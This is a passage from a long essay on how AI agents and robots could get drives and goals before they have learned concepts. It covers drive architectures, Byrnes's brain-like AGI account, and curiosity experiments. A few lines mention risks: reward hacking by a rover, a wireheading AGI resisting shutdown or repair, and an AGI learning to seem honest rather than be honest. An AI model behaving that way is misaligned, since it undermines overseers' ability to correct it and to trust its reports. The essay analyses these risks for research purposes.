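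The agent also tries to keep each need within an acceptable range instead of maximising its satisfaction. Mikeda and Goertzel mention the "pathological caretaker" who would try to maximise nurturing forever. The robot that followed the child everywhere with its arms out would be an example.

Mikeda and Goertzel have proposed this architecture but not fully implemented it. They call it an architectural synthesis with partial formalisation, and they illustrate it with a meditation companion and a research assistant but report no tests of either. They have not yet worked out how the scoring rule fits with the mathematical stability guarantee that is supposed to govern the whole system.

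### How the designs compare

In *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems*, Nick Hawes asks how a system encodes its drives, how it generates goals and how it selects among them. These three questions make the differences easier to see. The table also includes Coddington's MADbot, the architecture behind the Mars rover.

| Design | How it encodes drives | How it generates goals | How it selects a goal |
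|---|---|---|---|
| CLARION | Strength computed from deficit and stimulus | Drives support goals according to their relevance | Random choice that favours stronger goals |
| MicroPsi | Distance from a target value | Learned links between urges and situations | Strongest urge, with a threshold that protects the current motive |
| LIDA | Feelings | Attraction and aversion | Anything from a quick alarm to deliberation |
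| MADbot | A variable such as battery charge, with a threshold | A ready-made goal for each drive | Left for further work |
| Mikeda and Goertzel | Distance from an acceptable range | Rules, memory and a language model suggest actions | Quick and careful scores, blended |

The middle question gets the least satisfactory answers. It is fairly easy to represent needs as numbers and choose the largest, but harder to supply the content of a goal such as "find food". In MADbot, the programmer supplies it. When the battery charge falls below a threshold, the program creates the goal of recharging, which the planner can express using the waypoints and recharge points it has already been given. Mikeda and Goertzel admit that they specify what the sixth stage should produce more fully than how it should produce it. Their design also requires models of the world, the agent itself and the user, without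 which "the motivational machinery has nothing to work with". A robot has none of these models on its first day, so the design could not start then.

### Motives that serve no reward

In CLARION and MicroPsi, satisfying a need also produces a reward that the system learns from. Many researchers go further and assume that every motive must ultimately serve some reward. Aaron Sloman argued against this in a 2009 essay that distinguished reward-based from architecture-based motivation.

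Sloman argues that an animal can have a motive simply because of how its mind works, without expecting or receiving a reward for acting on it. He starts from reflexes. When something flies towards a person's eye, the eye shuts without the person having to calculate that blinking will be beneficial. Sloman points out that a similar mechanism could produce a new motive instead of a movement. Evolution could preserve this mechanism if the resulting motives tended to help the animal's ancestors. For example, a small child might want to put one block on top of another simply because seeing two blocks triggers this motive. What she learns about balance may help her build a shelf years later.

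MADbot confirms Sloman's claim that a motive can arise without serving a reward. One of the rover's drives, "acquire-data", monitors the time since the rover last collected new data. When this exceeds a threshold, the program creates the goal of taking a panoramic picture. This mechanism takes only a few lines of code. In Coddington's example, the rover is partway through a plan to photograph two sites when the planner inserts the panorama ahead of the remaining steps. The rover computes no reward for this and has no use for the picture. The picture benefits the scientists who receive it, much as play can have evolutionary benefits that a child may not be seeking.

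A system motivated by rewards can behave differently from one motivated by goals, if a reward is a number that the system uses to change what it tends to do. A reward-driven rover that found a way to raise the number without taking pictures might learn to do that instead. It might also stop taking pictures if they no longer brought rewards. MADbot has no such number and would keep taking pictures even after the scientists had left, though it could still fail if something reset the clock without a picture being taken. Achieving a goal could also be called a reward, but if the word means only that a motive has been satisfied, then every motive serves a reward by definition, and the word doesn't help explain how the system works.

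The argument does not establish how common such motives are in people. A child playing with blocks may well receive an internal reward from learning, but watching her play is not enough to show whether she does. The robot's makers need to know only that such motives are possible. They could build in a motive to turn towards crying without giving the robot a score to protect, but they would still have to specify what counts as crying.

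### The first day with drives

Suppose a robot's makers build in needs for energy, certainty and company. The robot can measure how well each need is met without having a concept of a person. It measures energy by its battery charge, certainty by how often its predictions come true, and company by how often it hears a friendly tone of voice.

In the morning the battery is at 90 per cent, so the energy deficit is only 0.1. The robot has learned almost nothing, so nearly all its predictions fail, and the deficit for certainty is 0.9. This need dominates, so the robot watches whatever it cannot predict, including the child. (Whether curiosity of this kind can organise behaviour over a longer period is a separate question.)

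The battery is at 20 per cent, and a built-in routine steers the robot towards the infrared signal from its dock. As the battery fills, MicroPsi's learning rule links the urge for energy to the corner, hum and small blue light that the robot perceives at that moment. After a few weeks, these features have combined into a concept of a place. One day the robot is low on charge in the garden, where it cannot pick up the signal. The urge now activates the concept, and the robot has the explicit goal of being in the humming corner. Means-ends analysis can then put the subgoal "door open" above that goal on the stack.

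Nobody wrote this goal, and it consists entirely of concepts the robot learned for itself. The makers avoided the missing-concept problem for energy because they defined the need by the state of the battery, so they did not have to know in advance how the robot would represent the dock.

The same process works less well for the child. It would link her friendly tone to the need for company, which would again produce attachment rather than protection. CLARION's nurturance drive looks more suitable, since it is supposed to make an agent care for others in need. But the formula for its strength includes a stimulus that has to rise when somebody is in need, and on the first day the robot has no way to detect that.

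### What a drive can detect

Critics can turn this into an objection to all drives. Every drive needs a detector, and the designer must define in advance what the detector responds to. Drives would then have the same problem as written goals, but it would be harder to notice because the definition is part of a formula.

The objection is correct about the need for detectors, and existing programs have often avoided the difficulty by supplying the information a detector would have to find. Gomez and Sun set the stimulus for the achievement drive to 0.7 for all their simulated participants. In another CLARION simulation, agents with a food drive wandered over a grid, and the program gave each agent the location of the nearest food. In a simulated nursery from Sloman's group, each module had a concern, such as caring for the babies, and searched a database of beliefs for anything relevant to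 it. These simplifications are reasonable for studying how motives compete, but we learn little from them about how a robot could detect a need for itself.

A robot can still detect many things without learned concepts. It can read quantities inside its own body, as MADbot's drives do when they monitor the battery, the time since new data, the free space in memory and the distance travelled since the rover last checked its position. It can also respond to simple features of its sensor data, such as warmth, loudness, contact, rapid movement or a voice within a certain range of pitch. It can track its own performance by counting failed actions and wrong predictions, which is how Bach's needs for competence and certainty work. People can also send it agreed signals, such as pressing a button when they are pleased with it.

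"The child is safe" belongs to none of these groups, because it depends on what could happen next, whereas a detector responds to what is happening now. A girl leaning happily on a balcony railing looks and sounds the same whether the railing is firm or loose. To tell the difference, the robot needs a world-model in which railings can give way and children can fall. It must also recognise her from behind and in a winter coat, and allow for the possibility that she is in danger in a room where it cannot see her.

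Designers can reply that animals manage without a detector for anything so abstract. Bach treats survival as an abstract concept and gives his agents demands for food, water and physical integrity instead. An agent that satisfies these will usually survive, even if it has no concept of survival. The makers could similarly build in drives to approach crying, to stay near small moving things that make high-pitched sounds, and to make a noise when such a thing gets close to strong heat. Together, these drives might prevent quite a few accidents in the first months.

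This is a good reply for dangers that the makers foresaw, but drives of this kind work only as long as the detectors respond to the right things, and conditions change. People who like sweetness because it once indicated energy can satisfy the liking with a sweetener that contains almost none. MADbot has a "safety" drive that creates the goal of reaching a safe state when the rover fails to carry out an action. If the rover successfully carried out every step of a plan to drive over a cliff, the drive would not create this goal until it was too late. The robot's makers want it to notice dangers they never thought of, and a list of warning signals cannot detect those.

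So the objection does not show that a drive is as hard to define as a goal. A drive can use anything the robot can measure on its first day and still lead to goals that involve concepts it learns later, as happened with the humming corner. That worked because the robot could keep reading its battery to check whether it had found the right place. The robot has no similar gauge for the child's safety, so motivation that began with a warm voice or a cry would have to transfer to the thought of a silent child on a balcony, when none of its detectors is responding.

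## Motives trained by reward onto learned concepts

A robot that had learned to predict crying could be troubled by the thought of a child falling before anyone had cried. Steven Byrnes has worked out in some detail how a system might learn this. On his account, the brain first learns concepts, then attaches motivation to them through reward. He wants to know how to do the same safely in an AGI that learns roughly as a brain does, which nobody has built yet.

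### Two subsystems

*Two subsystems*, the third post in Byrnes's online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. It produces useless output at first and builds a world-model from experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its mostly innate circuits run reflexes, regulate things like hunger, and compute reward.

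Both subsystems process information from the senses because of the missing-concept problem. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because this often means that a bird is diving at it. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but its genes cannot connect the neurons that recognise them to the running response, because experience determines which neurons those will be. Instead, a cruder detector evolved in the brainstem, and it triggers the running directly.

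The robot's makers face the same difficulty, because on the first day they do not know whether or where the concept of a child will form in the network.

### How a thought becomes attractive

Byrnes connects the two subsystems with a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. He uses "thought" for whatever the world-model represents at a given moment, including what the system sees, remembers, expects and plans. Each assessor takes the current thought as input and predicts one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as a sweet taste or pain. It then corrects itself based on whether the signal arrives. This is how the thought "I'm about to eat that cake" can make someone's mouth water, even though the brainstem has no concept of cake.

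The Steering Subsystem uses these predictions, and its own readings of hunger, pain and so on, to compute a valence, a number that is positive for attractive thoughts and negative for aversive ones. A thought with high valence lasts and can control movement, while one with low valence is soon replaced. Suppose the robot is thinking "keep vacuuming", which has a valence of 0.3, when the thought "lift the child off the chair" occurs to it, with a valence of 0.6. The new thought replaces the old one, and the robot puts down the vacuum cleaner.

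One assessor predicts the valence itself, and the Steering Subsystem can either adopt this prediction or override it. Byrnes discusses an experiment in which rats had learned to avoid a lever associated with disgustingly salty water. When the experimenters made the rats salt-deficient, they approached the lever at once, without first learning that the salt now tasted good. On Byrnes's reading, the valence assessor still predicted a negative valence, but another assessor predicted a salty taste, and the brainstem of a rat that needs salt assigns a positive valence to that prediction.

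### Wanting only what one has a concept of

Byrnes uses the term "credit assignment" for the process that updates the assessors. It makes a concept attractive if the concept was active when something good happened, and aversive if it was active when something bad happened. Since the process can only work on concepts the system already has, Byrnes concludes that nobody can want or plan to bring about a pattern they have never conceived of, even if they would find it rewarding once they encountered it.

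One of Byrnes's readers doubted this, arguing that someone who loves two breeds of cat already likes a third, similar breed that they have never heard of. Byrnes replied that they *would* like it if it occurred to them, which is different from already liking it. A woman asked whether she already liked her boyfriend a year before she knew he existed would probably say no.

The robot's makers could build in a reward for the sound of a child laughing. The first laugh would then be rewarding, but the robot could not have set out to cause it. The robot must form some concept of laughter, and that concept must gain valence, before the robot can plan to make the child laugh by rolling a ball.

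Byrnes accepts that explicit goals require the system to have the relevant concepts already, but he can start motivating it before it has them. Reward can shape its thoughts as soon as it has any, and a concept can begin to gain valence while it is still forming. Like Loosemore, Byrnes thinks the early period requires curiosity, along with a built-in attraction to human faces and speech, since a robot that was only curious might spend its time on something irrelevant, such as the shapes of clouds. He cites research suggesting that newborn babies' brainstems direct their attention to faces.

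As in Loosemore's design, the makers do not have to find the finished concept first. The learning rule attaches valence to whichever concepts are active, which may be the wrong ones.

### The teddy bear gets the credit

Suppose the robot finds the girl standing on a chair beside the stove, reaching for her teddy bear. It lifts her and the bear down, and she thanks it. Her friendly tone triggers a reward of 1. Three of the robot's concepts are active at that moment. "Teddy bear" has an activity of 1, because the bear is right in front of the camera. "Child's face" has an activity of 0.6. "Child out of danger", which the robot has only begun to learn, has an activity of 0.2.

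To a first approximation, Byrnes thinks that whatever thought is active gets the credit. He does not commit himself to an exact rule, but a standard one for training simple predictors shows what he has in mind. The assessor predicts a reward of

V = Σ *w(i)x(i)*,

where *x(i)* is the activity of concept *i* and *w(i)* is its weight. When the actual reward *r* arrives, each weight changes by

Δ*w(i)* = α(*r* − V)*x(i)*.

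The learning rate α is 0.5 here, and all the weights start at 0. The first prediction is therefore 0 and the error is 1, so the weight of "teddy bear" rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The table shows what happens if the same scene repeats.

| Concept | Activity | Weight after one scene | After two | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Child's face | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
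| Child out of danger | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| *Reward the robot now predicts* | | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The bear gains five times as much as the child's safety, simply because it was closer to the camera.

Once the robot predicts the reward correctly, the error is 0 and the weights stop changing. If the robot then develops a much better concept of safety with a weight of 0, that weight stays at 0 even when the concept is fully active in this scene, because there is no error left to learn from. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". Psychologists have studied a similar effect in animals, called blocking, since the 1960s.

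More varied experience corrects part of the mistake. If the robot finds the bear alone under the sofa and nobody thanks it, it predicted a reward of 0.71 and received 0, so the bear's weight drops to 0.36. After enough scenes of both kinds, the weights are 0 for the bear, 1.5 for the face and 0.5 for safety. The face still has three times the weight of safety because the two have always been active together in that proportion. To separate them, the robot would need scenes in which it sees her face, she is in danger and the reward is lower. But the detector only measures tone of voice, and she may chat happily while she climbs, in which case the reward would not drop and more experience of this kind could not teach the robot the difference.

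Brains have ways of directing credit to likely causes. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they do not learn to associate tastes with shocks or sounds with vomiting. Byrnes suggests that the assessor for nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds. Food poisoning takes hours, and neurons that represent a taste seem to stay in a special state for several hours after firing, so that they can still be credited. Designers could similarly give the robot's social assessors information only from a part of the network that processes faces and voices. This would probably exclude the bear, but it would not help to distinguish the girl's face from her safety.

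### A silent child on the balcony

Assessors respond to thoughts as well as events, so they can motivate the robot when none of its detectors is responding. Suppose the girl has fallen off the sofa a few times and cried, and the robot's makers gave crying a negative reward. The concept "child falls" now has a strongly negative valence. When she leans on the balcony railing, the robot's world-model predicts that the loose railing could give way. The plan "leave her there" brings up the thought of a fall and becomes aversive, but "call her inside" does not, so the robot calls her even though she is silent and content.

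It would do this even if it knew that a child who falls from the third floor may not cry at all. Byrnes argues that a system of this kind chooses the plan that its assessors currently favour, not the one with the highest expected reward, and merely knowing about future rewards may not change those assessors. He gives the example of cocaine, which he is confident would give him intense feelings. Imagining it leaves him more or less indifferent because he has only read about it, whereas taking it would change his assessors.

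For the same reason, Byrnes does not expect such a system to care only about its own reward signal. Seeking that signal directly is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. To want the signal, the system would need a concept of it, and credit assignment would have to make that concept attractive. Byrnes thinks this will probably happen to some extent. But the system will also have other desires if any other concept has ever gained positive valence. He still considers a wireheading AGI dangerous, because it might try to stop people from switching it off or repairing it.

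The robot's owner can no longer read its goals from a list, but if each drive has its own assessor, she can learn something from the scores. She might see that the thought of standing in the kitchen doorway scores 0.5 for company and 0.1 for curiosity. If the Steering Subsystem simply adds these numbers, the thought has a valence of 0.6. She could immediately lower the valence to 0.2 by multiplying the company score by 0.2, which would also make every long-term plan that depends on company less attractive. Byrnes compares this to turning a steering wheel, but admits that a driver can see the road much better than anyone can see what an AGI is trying to do.

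She could not cancel a subgoal just by cancelling the goal it came from. Byrnes remembers that when he got his first smartphone, he took it out only because he wanted to check Twitter. After a while he took it out without knowing why, because credit assignment had made the action attractive in itself. He suspects that there is no deep distinction in the brain between means and ends. The brain's subgoals can therefore persist after the goals that produced them are gone, as they can in NARS.

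### Goals that take over once chosen

In Byrnes's account, an explicit goal is one kind of thought among many. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, gives goals a much larger role. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) argue that people usually start from a goal and look for actions that would achieve it, rather than mostly reacting to their situation or working out where each possible action would lead. Starting from a goal takes less computation, because the number of possible futures grows very quickly. Newell and Simon's planners worked backwards from goals in much the same way, but a goal in O'Reilly and colleagues' model also has an emotional side. It links an outcome that matters to the person, perceptions that show how close the outcome is, and a plan of action.

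Their main hypothesis is that the brain values things differently before and after it commits to a goal. While choosing a goal, it carefully weighs benefits against drawbacks. After committing, it mainly values progress towards the goal, and each step releases dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. This could explain why someone may deliberate at length over which game to play and then play solitaire for three hours. If progress stalls for long enough, the person gives up. The brain also keeps a more balanced record of effort and reward, which it uses the next time the person considers the same goal.

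Such commitment would help the robot finish the floor, but it could endanger the girl. Once the robot has engaged "floor clean", it measures progress by the area cleaned, which does not reflect any danger to a child on a chair. A fixed circuit could interrupt the robot if she screamed, but if she were quiet, the robot would have to think of the danger while its current goal drew its attention to the floor.

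O'Reilly and colleagues require an active goal to be concrete, have a clear end and be achievable within hours or perhaps a few days, so "child safe" could not be an active goal in this model. It would have to stay in the background and produce active goals such as "child off chair". Since the model also allows goals to be "nested and stacked", the result would look rather like a goal stack whose bottom item is never removed.

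Byrnes's and O'Reilly's accounts fit together fairly well. Credit assignment could explain how an outcome comes to matter emotionally, and goal engagement could explain why the robot keeps working towards it. The robot still needs concepts, because it cannot track its progress towards a state it cannot recognise. O'Reilly and his colleagues support their principles partly with everyday observations, such as his children's obsession with Lego, and partly with a computer model of the relevant brain areas. The model shows that the principles can work together, but not that the brain follows them.

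### How much of this is neuroscience?

The strongest evidence for Byrnes's account comes from findings about animals, including the innate detectors in the brainstem, the experiments on taste and nausea, and the small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression or parental care. These findings make it plausible that fixed circuits produce some motives and that learning attaches others to things the animal has experienced.

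His claim that nearly all of the brain except the hypothalamus and brainstem learns from scratch is more contentious. He points out that the telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the Learning Subsystem, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 22 per cent in frogs. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour needs a large telencephalon, but they do not show that it starts out without useful content.

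The assessors are a hypothesis about how the parts work together, and Byrnes presents the overall picture as his current belief, not a consensus. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises it as a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. Its writer knows the subject and already held a similar view, having suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific signals for training its different parts. Byrnes's ideas about the circuits behind human kindness are more speculative still, and his proposals for AGI now depend on them.

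### Choosing the reward but not the motive

One objection is that designers choose the reward but not the concept it attaches to. The robot's makers rewarded a friendly voice, hoping the robot would become a protector, but it might have learned to collect teddy bears instead.

Byrnes largely agrees. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, his most recent long treatment of the problem, he calls the choice of reward by far the most important way for designers to intervene. He also writes that he does not know how to make a complicated aim described in ordinary language the central motive of such an AGI. He has ideas for aims that are simple or concrete, aims that some signal can check immediately, and aims that concern people's feelings. "Child safe" is not simple, and no signal can check it, so he would have to approach it through feelings.

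Byrnes therefore starts from two rewards that he believes the human brain computes. Sympathy Reward is positive when someone thinks a friend feels good and negative when they think the friend feels bad. Approval Reward works the same way, but for the friend's feelings about that person. Byrnes explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. He thinks it also leads to pride in one's own character, which can keep people honest when nobody is watching. He would leave out the corresponding rewards for making enemies suffer and for provoking them.

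A robot with only Sympathy Reward might keep the girl permanently drugged, since she would feel wonderful. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this by making the robot respect what people want. He finds the effects of Approval Reward hard to predict, and the effects of combining the two rewards even harder.

To compute either reward, fixed circuits need a signal of what another person feels. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI watch many people, for example on video, until it has formed concepts of their emotions, and then having programmers find and label those concepts. This again requires searching inside a trained network, but the search may be easier than finding the concept "child safe", because there are far fewer emotions than dangers and examples of happy and frightened faces are easy to collect.

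The circuits also have to respond to the right beings. Byrnes thinks that people have innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. A robot with similar detectors might fail to recognise some people, or respond to things that only look like people. He worries that an AGI could care so much about teddy bears' welfare that it spends resources on them that should go to humans. These bears would gain valence because they have faces, whereas the bear in the kitchen gained it because it was in front of the camera.

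Even with a reliable detector for people, the robot could come to value the parents' peace of mind, as in the pointers problem, because their praise depends on what they believe. Byrnes sees a similar risk with honesty. Seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because the other person reacts to the impression the AGI makes.

For this reason, Byrnes does not want to rely on approval alone. He has noticed that people often become proud of something they already enjoy, as when someone who loves wine becomes a connoisseur. An AGI with an innate dislike of confusion might similarly come to take pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. It could then tell people honestly what it thinks they should do about more dangerous AI systems. Byrnes is still unsure how such pride develops, and he finds the method convoluted. He writes of the overall plan, "I hate it and expect it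 to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less.

Designers must also decide how long credit assignment should continue. On the balcony, the robot protected the girl because its assessors had not adjusted to the possibility of a silent fatal fall. That protection could disappear if the assessors kept learning until they matched the reward exactly. But if the designers stopped the updates while the robot was still learning about the world, its concepts would change and the old weights might no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but tentatively prefers to keep updating, since people also live with this problem.

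*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a less demanding standard, under which an AI's motives need not resemble human ones as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets where it could do serious harm. If the robot always moves the girl away from the stove, her parents may not care whether it values her, her face or their praise. The essay concedes that this does not answer every worry, such as the possibility that an AI with long-term aims will find a harmful route that its scruples do not forbid. The standard is also harder to apply to a robot that has to prevent accidents as well as avoid causing them, because its makers can test it only on dangers they have thought of, such as stoves and balconies.

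## Whether motivation can be coherent before concepts exist

Byrnes's account works only once the robot has some concepts for reward to attach to. On its first day it has none, so both he and Loosemore rely on curiosity to drive its early behaviour. Curiosity would make the robot do something, but it is less clear that its behaviour in those first weeks would amount to coherent motivation, or that a system needs motivation to learn concepts.

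### The bootstrapping argument

In the 2005 message about the AI that lies in its crib and dribbles, Loosemore called curiosity the "default motivation" of such a system. He did not spell out why it would need one. An argument for his remark might run as follows:

1. A system that starts without concepts has to form them from experience.
2. What it experiences depends largely on what it does.
3. It will not do enough of the right things unless something motivates it.
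4. This motivation has to work before the concepts exist, so nobody can state it in those concepts.

The second step is easy to underestimate. A robot that never leaves its dock may record ten thousand hours of video, but all of it will show the same wall.

If the argument is sound, an AGI that learns its concepts cannot run entirely on goals stated in those concepts. This conclusion is fairly modest, because the first motive could still be a written goal about sensor readings, such as keeping the crying down, and the robot could switch to explicit goals once it had the vocabulary. The argument also does not show whether the first motive would be any good. Its weakest step is the third, because a robot could also learn from random movements or from experience that someone else selects for it.

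### Three senses of "coherent"

A system can have a consistent direction over time without any idea of where it is going. Its direction is consistent if what it does in one hour carries on from what it did in the last. This is true of a moth circling a lamp, and of a robot that learns to turn towards sounds on Monday and to reach for what it finds there on Tuesday.

A system chooses consistently if its preferences do not contradict each other. If the robot prefers pushing a ball to looking at the wall, and the wall to the television, it should not prefer the television to the ball. A system that gives every option a number and takes the highest is consistent at any one moment, because the order of numbers is never circular. To be consistent over time, it also has to recognise the ball as the same option when it next encounters the ball.

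The most demanding sense of coherence is the pursuit of a represented end. The system represents a state that does not hold yet and chooses its actions because they lead there, as the robot did with "cup in kitchen". Most advantages of explicit goals depend on this kind of coherence.

A system without concepts can have a consistent direction, and it can choose consistently to the extent that it can tell situations apart. The only goals it can represent and pursue are those defined by raw sensor readings. Experiments with curiosity-driven machines show how much a system can achieve through consistent direction and choice.

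### Progress as a motive

Suppose the robot constantly predicts what its sensors will register next and scores its errors from 0 (no error) to 1. It has tried three activities.

| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for raw error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static on the television | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Looking at the wall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

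If the makers reward the robot for large prediction errors, it will sit in front of the static, which it can never learn to predict. If they reward it for learning progress, meaning the recent fall in its error, it will push the ball. Once it has learned to predict the ball, its error stops falling, the reward drops to 0 and the robot moves on, perhaps to a door that it couldn't understand a month earlier.

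Learning progress is about the best candidate for a motive that needs no concepts. The reward is defined without reference to objects such as balls or doors, and depends only on the robot's own errors, which the robot can calculate on its first day.

Both kinds of reward are over thirty years old. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber first rewarded machines for raw error in 1991. Noise caused problems almost immediately, and the first proposed solution was to reward machines for errors that shrink over time.

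### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, gave a robot learning progress as its only drive. Their program stores each experience as a list of numbers recording the sensor readings, the motor actions and the next sensor readings. Once it has collected enough experiences, it divides them into two regions so that outcomes within each region are as alike as possible, and it keeps dividing regions as more experiences arrive. Each region has its own predictor and error record. To measure progress in a region, the program compares the average of roughly the last 25 errors with the same average from 15 predictions earlier. Apart from some random actions, it then chooses actions that fall in the region with the most progress.

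The regions solve a problem in earlier programs, which compared the robot's present error with its error a moment before, even if it had changed activities in between. If its error is 0.8 when it tries to grip a cup and 0.1 when it looks at the wall, turning from the cup to the wall counts as progress of 0.7, although the robot has learned nothing. Practising the grip might bring only 0.02. Oudeyer and colleagues expect such a robot to become unstable and concentrate on sudden switches between activities. It ranks its options by a number, but what the number measures changes from one moment to the next. To choose consistently, the robot has to recognise which situations are of the same kind, which is already a small step towards having concepts.

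They first tested the program in a simulation of a wheeled robot and a toy. The toy moved at random when the robot made sounds in one band of frequencies, stood still for a second band and jumped to the robot for a third. The robot started with no information about the bands. After about 250 actions it mostly made the sounds that brought the toy to it, since the distance to the toy was then easy to predict because it was always zero. Later it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, when the distance depended on the robot's own wheels. It rarely made the sounds that led to random movement. One of its divisions fell at a frequency of 0.35, close to a real boundary at 0.34. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the effect of its wheels about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

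The main experiment put an AIBO, a dog-shaped robot made by Sony, on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite or bash. The AIBO could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg, and crouch and bite. In one typical run, it began with random actions, then only moved its head, then bit in every direction, and then swung its leg without looking at what it might hit. Next, it looked around one of the toys for a while, repeatedly bit the toy that it could get its mouth round, and finally learned to bash the other one.

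Each experiment took hours, so the researchers trained a model of the play mat on several thousand recorded actions and ran 200 more experiments in simulation. The robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run, and of regular successful bashing in 78 per cent. In 34 per cent, it followed the whole sequence, looking around first and making misdirected attempts at both biting and bashing before well-directed ones. In some runs the order was different, much as some infants crawl before they can sit.

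Nobody had given the AIBO the task of biting anything, so this is good evidence that a motive without concepts can give behaviour a consistent direction over hours. But the researchers had made the robot's world easy to divide up. They stuck visual tags on the toys and gave the robot three ready-made sensors, which detected an object in view, something in its mouth and something swinging in front of it. The toys also came to rest after every action, so the robot never had to plan more than one step ahead. The third sensor sometimes responded to people walking past, so the robot could register a person and a bashed toy as the same event. The household robot would have to learn the difference without such sensors.

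### Noisy screens

Many later researchers went back to raw prediction error, which works well with large neural networks, and tried to make it less sensitive to noise. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues computed the error on selected features of the scene. To get these features, they trained a network to work out which action the agent had taken from the views before and after it. A curtain moving in the draught doesn't help identify the action, so the features will probably leave it out, and the agent then gets no reward for failing to predict it.

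An agent can learn a surprising amount from this simple signal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 games and other simulated environments without telling them the score. Agents using Pathak's kind of features scored higher than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. A large-scale version discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Agents also tended to avoid dying, even though dying carried no penalty, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

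Such an agent was only avoiding the familiar start of the game, though an onlooker might think it wanted to survive. If the start had been the least predictable part, the agent would presumably have tried to die as often as possible. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and high scores often go together because designers make games in which seeking something new leads to progress. In a few games, such as Atlantis, the curious agents did worse than random ones. Houses aren't designed to make new things good for a robot, so curiosity could lead it to something dangerous, such as a stove.

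They also tested the problem with noise in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching the last room never found it, while agents with added curiosity usually learned to get there every time. When the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the last room in the end. Pathak's features do not remove this distraction, because the agent's own action changes the screen.

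A robot that sits in front of a television all day has a perfectly consistent direction. Coherence in this sense doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn anything, so the choice of signal matters a great deal. A recent experiment suggests that measuring progress is harder than it looks in the table of three activities. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) placed agents in a grid of 900 squares. Half of the squares always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the others showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent could predict the learnable half.

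| What the agent looked for | Average final error |
|---|---|
| Large prediction errors | 7.11 |
| Squares it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Progress after a single update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Errors above the expected noise | 1.86 |

The agent that looked for progress did worse than the one that wandered about. The first agent compared its error just before and after a single update, and one observation is weak evidence of whether it was improving. Oudeyer's program avoids this problem by averaging over many similar situations.

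Bhaskara and Wang use a second network that learns to estimate how much error will remain in each situation once training is over. The reward is the present error minus this estimate. If the estimates are 0.9 for the static and 0.05 for both the ball and the wall, the rewards are 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for the static, 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 for the ball and 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 for the wall. The agent now looks for what it has yet to learn. The reasoning is that successive improvements add up to the first error minus the last. If the error for the ball falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.05, the improvements of 0.2 and 0.35 add up to 0.55, which is 0.6 − 0.05. To improve as much as possible in total, the agent should go where that difference is largest.

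The second network learned the noise level of the random squares within about 400 steps, long before the agent could predict the other half. Learning how hard something is to predict is apparently easier than learning to predict it. But the experiment covered one small world with five runs per method, and wandering works unusually well in a grid without walls. How the method performs with camera images or a real robot is still unknown.

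### From a direction to an end

The AIBO bit the same toy over and over because biting was improving its predictions, and it stopped when they no longer improved. It looked as if it wanted the toy in its mouth, but moving the toy would test this. A robot that represented "toy in mouth" as its goal would search for the toy, whereas the AIBO would make worse predictions for a while and might explore the empty spot instead.

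A small addition would give the robot ends of its own. It could store the sensor readings from outcomes it has reached, pick one that doesn't currently hold, and try to bring it about. Researchers call agents that set their own goals in ways like this autotelic. If the AIBO chose "mouth sensor on" while its mouth was empty, it would be pursuing a represented end, though a very primitive one that either the toy or a slipper would satisfy. Its goals could only be as good as its categories for describing outcomes. Addison's 2026 agents also choose new goals for themselves, but they start with a vocabulary for stating them.

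The AIBO's regions do not provide such a vocabulary. In *In Defense of the Neo-Piagetian Approach*, Licato and Bringsjord (2011) discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's requirement that a thinker be able to recombine concepts freely. Anyone who can think "if A, then B", for example, can also think "if B, then A". Fodor concluded that a concept cannot be a statistical summary of examples, because such summaries do not combine properly. The typical pet fish is orange, even though neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is. Licato and Bringsjord think Fodor's requirement is too strict, because a thinker can combine two concepts in several ways and then discard the silly results, for example by asking where a boy would keep his pet shark.

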